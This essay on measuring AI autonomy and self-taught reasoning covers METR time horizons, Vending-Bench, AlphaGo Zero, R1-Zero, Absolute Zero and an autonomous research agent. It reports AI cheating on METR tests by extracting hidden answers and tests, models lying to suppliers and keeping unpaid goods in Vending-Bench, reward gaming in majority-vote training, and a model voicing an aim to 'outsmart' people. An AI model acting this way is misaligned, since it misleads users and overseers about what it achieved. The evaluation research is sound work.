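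These figures are less precise than they look. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ranges from 75 to 350 minutes. The last three figures also come from a larger set of tasks, which METR introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). On that set, Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes and GPT-5's from 137 to 214, although neither model had changed. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' values by up to about a quarter.

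METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The tasks take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If a model completes most of the longest ones, its success rate doesn't fall to 50 per cent within the data, so METR has to extrapolate. Longer tasks would help, but timing a person on a single 160-hour task would take four working weeks.

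Equal multiples on this scale may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

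METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

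In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates how long AI can work on real projects. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal work, where the task length that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. As with Anthropic's usage records, this may partly be because staff handed over harder tasks as the agents improved. But METR's evidence also supports Naam's argument, because agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the whole result had to be good enough instead of just passing automatic tests.

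### What a time horizon means for unattended work

Few people would leave a system alone with work that it gets wrong half the time, so they need to know its horizon at a higher success rate. If the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, so its 80% horizon should be about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes. The model failed 20% of the time on 27-minute tasks, compared with the roughly 6% expected under a constant failure rate.

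Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the model:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original formula. If k is below 1, the failure rate is high at first and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the agent would therefore be more reliable on very short tasks and the person more reliable on very long ones.

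The formula predicts an 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 of about 44 minutes with k at 0.6, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long, and about 14 minutes with the human value of 0.37. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, since that would explain the gap, but Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other agents. Ord is puzzled and suspects noise, because there isn't much data on any one model.

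The uncertainty is much greater at 99%. The constant rate gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, whereas the revised formula gives about 15 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as his. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

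Suppose someone leaves Opus 4.5 overnight with 20 separate jobs that would each take a person 27 minutes. If the jobs resemble METR's tasks, it will get about 16 right, but the user may have to check all 20 to find the wrong ones. The 50% horizon of nearly five hours doesn't help the user decide whether this is acceptable.

It would be better to test the system on the kind of job it will actually do, because an agent may always succeed at some tasks of a given length and always fail at others. Even then, showing high reliability takes many trials. After 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 successes in a row.

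### When a system cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

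| How METR treats an attempt with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The same runs can therefore make Sol look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 or more than 20 times better. For a model this strong, only a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent, so the result depends on how those tasks are treated. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI.

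Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense when testing whether someone can leave a system alone, because a user who asks for a working program and gets one that only passes the tests doesn't have what they asked for. This rule may underestimate Sol's ability, though, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

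Testers could learn more by closing each loophole and running the same tasks again. They should also publish the exact instructions, because Sol's cheating rate depends partly on the test. METR thinks the wording of the prompt and the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

The usual scoring rule depends on people to catch cheating. METR uses models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff to flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then make the final decisions. Any cheating they miss counts as success and inflates the horizon. An ordinary user who leaves an agent to work alone has no such team, and may not discover that its program does nothing useful until it fails in real use.

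### How a model's own mistakes affect it

The formula pⁿ assumes that a system is as reliable on its hundredth step as on its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

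All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, yet even the best of the main group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching its fifteenth turn without an error. The models also became less accurate as the task went on. This could have been because the record of earlier turns was getting longer, or because it contained their mistakes. To find out which, the researchers rewrote the record with chosen proportions of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

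Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the record had no errors, and it fell further as the researchers added more wrong answers. Very large models handled a long, correct record almost perfectly but still got worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. After a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation of the text. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive job with practice.

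The effect mostly disappeared in reasoning models. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning at each turn were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The models also worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. For models that didn't reason, deleting old turns helped, but asking them to check their own answers didn't completely solve the problem.

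The researchers also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Very large models that answered directly, without reasoning first, managed at most six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. A model that fails at a long task may therefore still understand every step. However, the task is much simpler than real work, so success at it doesn't show that a model can carry out a long project.

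### Memory and learning on the job

A system that needs to remember what it has done can't delete the record. But a long record may not fit into the model's context, as with the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. If the harness drops the reason for an earlier decision, the model may reverse that decision or repeat a failed experiment.

Agents can also fail on long tasks for reasons other than running out of context space. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, a job made up of simple subtasks such as ordering stock and setting prices. Their performance often deteriorated over time, and some agents got stuck in strange loops and didn't recover. These failures weren't clearly connected to when the agent's context filled up.

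Models also learn little on the job. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so the system can retain what it learns only by keeping notes and putting them back into the model's context later. An agent with poor notes starts each session knowing little about the project, unlike an employee who has spent a year on it and knows a great deal that nobody wrote down. This weakness hardly affects METR's time horizons, because METR's tasks are self-contained and are also new to the people who do them.

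Researchers have begun to measure this kind of learning. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on vending operations across several sites and examines how their performance changes over time. It cites benchmarks that measure whether agents turn experience into reusable abilities. A tester could also give an agent a series of related jobs twice, once with its notes kept between jobs and once with them erased. The notes count as part of the system as long as no person edits them. If the agent improves only when it keeps the notes, it has learned from its own work.

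### A million steps without an error

A different approach is to check every step so that errors don't accumulate. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

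Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a model for each move. The model sees a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history, so it can't be misled by a long record of mistakes. It returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the chance that the vote is right is:

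p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The chance of completing the whole puzzle is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of 1,048,575. A model that gets 99 per cent of moves right has practically no chance without voting. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the chance is about 34 per cent, and with a lead of four it is about 99 per cent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making a very long task reliable can take fairly little extra computation per move.

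Voting can't correct a mistake that the model keeps repeating, so MAKER discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because such answers tended to come from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting. When an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, MAKER completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning.

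Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps themselves. They made each move one step, chose what information to pass to the next step, and put a strategy for solving the puzzle into every prompt. They say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not whether models can devise one. They chose the strategy that models most often suggest, so the models may not have needed to be given it. But a self-sufficient system would also have to recognise that the puzzle divides into moves and that the current position contains all the information needed for the next step.

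The removal test would give the system only the rules of the puzzle and let it work out the rest. The test could keep the voting, because it is a general method, but would have to remove the prompt written for this puzzle. In early experiments with multiplying large numbers, the researchers had agents divide the problem themselves, voting on how to do it, and got promising results.

Many tasks are harder to divide. A programmer tracking down a fault doesn't know the next step until the last one produces a result, and may need to remember something odd from two days earlier. Two good programmers may also choose different next steps, so counting identical answers wouldn't work. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many important problems can be suitably divided, or whether a system could find the right division at a reasonable cost.

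### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* has no fixed list of steps. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The agent has tools for notes and reminders, and it is told that it will get no additional help. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

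| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

These results, from September 2026, are averages over five or six runs. Cotra gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of a useful thing that AI couldn't do. The best models can now do it in simulation. According to Andon Labs, they tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of the deterioration seen in the original test.

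The best agents still earn far less than they could. Epoch AI reports an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times Astra's result. The estimate is not a score from people who took the test. If it is about right, these agents can keep the business going all year but still run it rather badly, for example by paying too much for stock.

An agent can also raise its score by being dishonest. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods it never paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The final balance includes any money made this way, whereas METR would usually count a forbidden shortcut as a failure. Lying wasn't necessary for a high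 score, since GPT-6 Astra earned one and Andon Labs never caught it lying. But an owner who looked only at the bank balance couldn't tell Astra's conduct from Sol's, and might not learn about the unpaid goods until a supplier complained.

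## Testing whether a system can learn to reason without human data or grading

A system can run a simulated business for a year without help and still owe its abilities to the people who wrote its training text, set its practice problems and graded its answers. The claim that a system learned to reason without these contributions is much stronger. Developers want systems that can learn this way because good training problems are expensive and people can't reliably grade work beyond their own abilities.

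### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known success is in Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned from expert human games before it practised against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, studied no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a cycle:

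1. A neural network starts with random weights, so at first it plays randomly. For any position, it returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, a program called a tree search explores 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It favours moves that have led to good positions, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
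3. AlphaGo Zero chooses a move based on how often the search visited each option. It plays both sides until the game ends, and a fixed rule determines the winner.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the results of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual winners.
5. If the new network wins more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the best one so far, it takes over the self-play.

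Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual winner (1 or −1), v is the network's estimate, p is the probability the network gave each move, and π is the share of the search that went to that move. Suppose the network gives a move a 10 per cent chance, but the search spends half its time on it because it leads to strong positions. Training then pushes the 10 per cent towards 50. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves for the network to learn from. AlphaGo Zero can learn from its own play because the network plays better with the search than without it.

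After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Silver and Hassabis (2017) concluded in *AlphaGo Zero* that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

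People still gave the system a good deal of help. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they supplied: the rules of Go, the legal moves in each position, the scoring rule, the board's grid structure, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They also designed the search and used an automatic optimiser to tune its settings with a network from an earlier run.

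The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the title "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" claimed too much. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argues that a true blank slate would have almost no built-in knowledge or ways of representing the world, and would learn nearly everything from experience. AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in its search method and gave its network convolutional layers, which recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. Most of the paper's 17 authors knew Go well, and one was a former European champion. DeepMind left rotations and reflections of board positions out of its later chess program, where they would have done harm, and Marcus points out that people had to make that choice too.

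Marcus is right about the title, but his objection doesn't undermine the main result. AlphaGo Zero did learn its strategy without human examples, because none of these contributions specifies which legal moves are good. Marcus also suspects that DeepMind had tried an older program with less built-in structure on Go and failed, but this is a guess.

The perfect scorer matters more for reasoning in general. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because a simple program could determine every legal move and winner, but no such program exists for judging legal arguments or historical explanations.

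### Automatically checked answers

Mathematics and code are closer to Go, because a program can check many of the answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on such problems. Developers had often first trained models on worked solutions, but DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

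Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain that the model wrote 16 answers to each question and earned a verifiable reward for each correct one. (It earned another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places.) Training then made answers more or less likely according to how they compared with the rest of the group:

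advantage = (reward − the group's average reward)/the group's standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the correct answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to reason in the ways that produced the four correct answers. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method works only if the model can already solve some of the problems.

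DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, a language model that had finished pre-training but not yet learned to follow instructions. At the start of reinforcement learning, it solved 15.6 per cent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and by the end it solved 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this during reinforcement learning.

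DeepSeek also trained its finished model, R1, on thousands of examples written in a more human style, among other additions. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the American examination, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, and did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8 per cent against 88.1). The additions mainly made the model's answers easier to read and the model better at following instructions. This is good evidence that human demonstrations weren't necessary at this stage, but people still provided the questions, the correct answers and the text for pre-training.

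Guo and colleagues say that the base model already had great potential, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power brought it out. They did not use another neural network to grade the reasoning problems because a model in training tends to learn to exploit such a grader's flaws. For tasks such as writing, which have no reliable automatic check, they relied on human annotation and kept reinforcement learning short.

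### A model that writes its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, went further by removing the human-made problems. They had one model both propose coding tasks and solve them, with a program that runs Python code to check the results. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden:

- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
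- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that works.
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on hidden examples.

To create deduction and abduction tasks, the model proposes a program and an input. Its prompt includes some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. Python runs the program to find the correct output. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. The model then tries to solve the remaining tasks, and Python checks its answers.

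The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of several attempts in which the model solves the task:

proposer's reward = 0 if r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the model solves in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it solves in seven. It receives nothing for impossible or trivial tasks. The proposer therefore maximizes its reward by finding tasks that are hard but solvable for the current model, and these become harder as the model improves.

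Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have learned without it. The table compares the resulting model with others of the same size that were trained on human-made problems.

| Model | Human-made training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before this training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
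| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The Absolute Zero model had the best average, and its mathematics score rose by 15 points although it had practised only on code. But the models trained on the most mathematics problems were still better at mathematics. The comparison also depends on the starting model, because Open-Reasoner-Zero began from the plain version of Qwen2.5-7B instead of the coding version. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to the plain version, its average rose from 39.8 to 46.8, below Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6. Self-made problems were therefore a good substitute for human ones, but not clearly better.

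Learning to propose better tasks contributed surprisingly little. Training only the solver still raised the plain model's score by 5.6 points, to 45.4, compared with a gain of 7 points in the full version.

"Zero data" here refers only to the last stage of training. Before that stage, the coding model had learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and could solve 80.5 per cent of the short programming problems in HumanEval+, a standard test. A network with random weights would almost never propose a program that ran, so it would have nothing to practise on. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because even random legal moves eventually produce a finished game with a winner.

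Larger models also gained more from Absolute Zero, with improvements ranging from 5.7 points for the smallest coding model to 13.2 for the largest. A Llama model that started out much weaker gained only 3.2, which fits the view that the method builds on what a model has already learned. The Llama model also occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" people and other machines, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that such training still needs human oversight.

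### Using the model's own answers as the grade

Absolute Zero still needs Python to determine the correct answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried to remove even this external check in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They had a model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded every answer that agreed with the most common one, without telling the model which answer was correct.

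This worked well at first. On two of the three training sets, the model reached about the same peak accuracy as one trained with the correct answers. On all three, its accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled. But on the third set, which contains 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, at about the same time as the model's reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Giving the same answer every time earns the full reward, because that answer always matches the majority.

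*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that earned full marks for two wrong answers after 846 steps of similar training on science problems. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, although the right expression appeared in its reasoning.

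The reward can fail even without this trick, because it strengthens whichever answer is most common at the start. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, express this as a formula. If p is the probability of the majority answer and training multiplies its weight by a factor m, the new probability is:

new p = pm/(pm + 1 − p)

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, the right answer 35 per cent of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. If m is 2, the wrong answer's probability rises to 62 per cent after one round and 96 per cent after five, while the right answer's falls to about 2 per cent. In practice, each training step shifts the probabilities in the same direction, but only part of the way.

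The same process helps when the model's most common answer is right. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly on a single attempt, but its most common answer over many attempts is right for 70, training it to always give that answer would raise its score from 50 to 70 per cent. The gain would look much like learning from correct answers, even if the model had learned nothing new.

He and colleagues tested this by training a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases the training only made the model more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Unexpectedly, training on problems that the model mostly got wrong could still lead it to the correct answer on two other problems, so the effects aren't confined to the training problem.

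Measures of confidence also have weaknesses. One measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Ten tokens at 90 per cent each give a score of about 35 per cent, while 100 such tokens give less than 0.003 per cent, so the model learns to write very short answers. Other measures average the model's uncertainty over the answer, and a model can lower that average by repeating predictable phrases.

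### Whether the collapse is inevitable

Work published in 2026 largely confirms that performance rises early and falls later. He et al. compared five self-generated rewards and varied four training settings. Performance eventually fell in nearly every combination, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The time to collapse depended mainly on what the model knew at the start. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also found that a model's existing logical ability largely determined whether such training succeeded.

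The amount of training material matters too. He and colleagues found that small sets of problems could avoid the collapse, which makes the method useful for adapting a model to a particular batch of questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to a shared direction in the model's weights, along which training on one problem also affects the others. In its experiments, removing this direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This weakens the case that the collapse is inevitable, but the paper's predictions of which runs would fail were no better than predicting that all of them would. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), it is still unsettled when training without correct answers works.

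Developers can also stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to find the best stopping point. This is sensible, but it reintroduces human grading if people supplied those answers. A developer who uses 200 graded problems this way can say only that the model needed very little human grading.

A more promising remedy is to base the reward on an external check, such as a program or a proof checker. This uses the generation-verification gap, the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In preliminary experiments reported by He and colleagues, this kind of reward kept improving the model without the usual collapse. Such checks don't become less reliable as a model grows more confident, but they exist only for some kinds of problem.

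### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers also disagree about what a model gains from reinforcement learning when the grading is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models could already produce the lines of reasoning their trained versions used, and that training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, could add new patterns of reasoning. If this is right, reinforcement learning alone mostly makes good answers more frequent, and a model needs a teacher to learn new ways to reason.

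A hypothetical example shows how training can make a model more accurate overall while reducing the range of problems it can solve. A base model solves Problem A in 2 per cent of attempts and Problem B in 1 per cent. After training, it solves A in 60 per cent of attempts but never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does far better. With 500 attempts at each, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

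By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if the training problems follow a planned progression, or curriculum. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* summarises the evidence more cautiously, saying that such training may mostly sharpen existing behaviour unless the model explores more widely. The narrowing may therefore be a fault of common training methods rather than a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

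AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence that no such general limit exists. It began with random play and discovered sequences of moves that professionals hadn't known. But its search regularly found better moves than the network would have chosen, whereas R1-Zero could learn only from answers it had already produced.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as something a base model can already do. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, so it produces the whole proof about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 98 per cent per step, it will succeed about 45 per cent of the time. The base model could technically have produced the proof, but too rarely for anyone to find it. It would be more reasonable to call the result a new ability, even though the base model could already do every step.

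For a judge, the improvement counts either way, because it raises the unaided success rate. The dispute matters more for claims about where the ability came from. If training only brings out what a base model learned from human text, a system that trains itself still depends on that text for its reasoning.

### Which human inputs each method removes

| Human input | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero | Absolute Zero | Majority-vote training |
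|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text or games in earlier training | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Worked solutions during reinforcement learning | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Practice problems | Removed | Kept | Removed, apart from one trivial program | Kept |
| Correct answers | Removed | Kept | Removed, because Python computes them | Removed, unless developers use some to decide when to stop |
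| An external check | Kept (the rules of Go) | Kept (known answers and code tests) | Kept (Python) | Removed |
| Design of the training method | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Every system in the table relies on some human input. AlphaGo Zero depends least on human data, but it can only play Go. The language models, which can reason about many subjects, were all first trained on human text.

### Checking a "zero data" claim

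A judge can apply the removal test to training as well as to a single run. The following checks don't require pre-training a large model again.

1. Ask which stage of training used no human data, and list what came before it. The list should include the base model, any starting examples, and the problems that developers used to choose settings or decide when to stop.
2. Find out who wrote the practice problems, who supplied the answers and what checked them. A program that compares answers with a human answer key still relies on human grading.
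3. Test the base model with the same prompts and tools, giving it one attempt per problem and then several hundred. This shows how much the training improved its usual answer and whether it can now solve problems that were previously out of reach.
4. Repeat the training with random rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites studies in which models improved even though the rewards were spurious. If a model rises from 40 to 60 per cent with the real rewards and to 52 with random ones, the content of the rewards explains only 8 of the 20 points.
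5. Repeat it with a different family of base models, and test all of them on problems newer than their pre-training data, in case the first model was only recalling answers.
6. Fix the length of the training in advance, continue well past the best score and publish the whole curve. A developer who reports only the peak may be hiding a collapse, and has used graded problems to find the peak.
7. If the claim is that the system needed no human data at any stage, ask for a run that starts from random weights. A small model on a simple task would be enough to test whether the method can get started.

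## Testing whether a system can choose its own problems and carry out research

AlphaGo Zero did not have to decide whether Go was worth playing or what counted as winning. In research, someone has to decide what to ask, what would count as an answer and when to stop looking. First Proof's organisers made all three decisions in advance. Making these decisions well without people is probably the hardest test of unaided reasoning, partly because researchers often disagree about how to mark the answers.

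### Five stages of research

Suppose a plant scientist notices that a crop does badly in wet years. She chooses a question, such as whether a fungus is responsible, and plans experiments that could distinguish fungal damage from waterlogged roots. She runs them, interprets the results, and judges whether the answer is important enough to publish or follow up. These stages overlap, because an odd result can lead her to choose a better question.

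A system may manage one of these stages alone and need people for the next, so a judge should assess each separately. King's robot scientist Adam was already planning and carrying out experiments in 2009. Most of the evidence since then, including First Proof, concerns execution. Two experiments from 2026 go further. One let a system choose its own problem, as long as a program could check the answer. The other gave agents a question but left the rest of the research to them.

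### Infinity Machine: from a goal to a report

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system with an autonomous mode that covers the whole research process. A person types a research goal in plain English, launches the program and does nothing more until a report appears. The default goal is to find an open problem in mathematics, quantum information or theoretical computer science and improve on the best known result, which must be an object or number that a program can check exactly.

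Separate agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude models, make the decisions that a person would otherwise make. A fixed program called the kernel, which the agents can't alter, passes work between them. The first run, on 26 October 2026, went as follows:

1. A "scout" agent searched catalogues of open problems and the literature, chose a problem, and wrote a problem statement, a verifier, a starting solution and some test cases with known outcomes. The problem was to find the largest set of 16-bit strings in which no two can become identical after each loses two bits. The scout gave the record as 215 strings.
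2. The kernel ran the verifier on the starting solution and the test cases to see whether it gave the known outcomes.
3. An auditor agent checked that the problem was still open and tried to fool the verifier with invalid solutions. None of its 18 attempts worked, but it found a public leaderboard on which others had already reached 223 strings. The kernel sent the task back to the scout, which corrected the record, and a second audit passed it.
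4. The kernel approved the task. Outside autonomous mode, a person has to approve any verifier that an agent writes.
5. Six agents, working two at a time, tried to find a set of 224 strings. None succeeded.
6. Another agent, which saw only the problem statement and the best solution, wrote its own checker and confirmed that the set of 223 strings was valid.
7. A final agent wrote a report, which stated that the result tied the public record and didn't beat it.

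The run took an hour and 42 minutes and cost $9.86. The audit was its most impressive part, because without it the system would probably have rediscovered a public solution and claimed a record. An agent searched for earlier solutions, which people had to do in the Erdős sweep. The audit isn't yet dependable, because in a later run, two literature services limited the agents' requests and the system went ahead after checking only the table that listed the record.

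Ganesan ran autonomous mode twice more that day, after changing the search strategies. He named a particular table of records for each run, so the scout chose only an entry within that table. In the second run it chose sorting networks for 31 inputs, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any 31 numbers in order. The record was 180 comparisons. The scout gave the sensible reason that people had improved the neighbouring entries but evolutionary search had never improved this one. The system found a network with 179 comparisons, but it failed on a single pattern of inputs, so it wasn't a sorting network. The second and third runs both ended in ties, and the three runs together cost $27.42.

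The second run also contained a serious mistake that none of the checks caught. Fewer comparisons are better, but the scout had written the scoring range backwards. A poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1, and the record of 180 scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364, so the system would have treated it as a worse result and left it out of the report. The checks tested whether the verifier accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked better ones higher. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on another task, but noticed it before any agent started work.

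Three ties are weak evidence about what the system can do. Even if it had an even chance of beating a record each time, it would fail all three times in one case out of eight. But the runs don't show that it can make discoveries by itself.

Ganesan does report several new results, including four improvements on catalogued problems in quantum information. These came from other campaigns, in which Ganesan chose the problems, wrote the verifiers and updated the agents' notes between sessions. One of these campaigns shows the difference between finding a result and interpreting it. Agents found a quantum state of two particles that could carry information through more noise than the catalogued record. The agents didn't notice that the two particles were independent of each other, which meant one was enough. Ganesan noticed this and worked out an exact formula.

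Autonomous mode also avoids much of what makes choosing a problem difficult. The scout can pick only problems that people have already catalogued as open and that a program can check, so it doesn't have to decide whether a new question is worth asking or what would count as a good answer. These limits exclude questions such as why a training method works, which have no record to beat.

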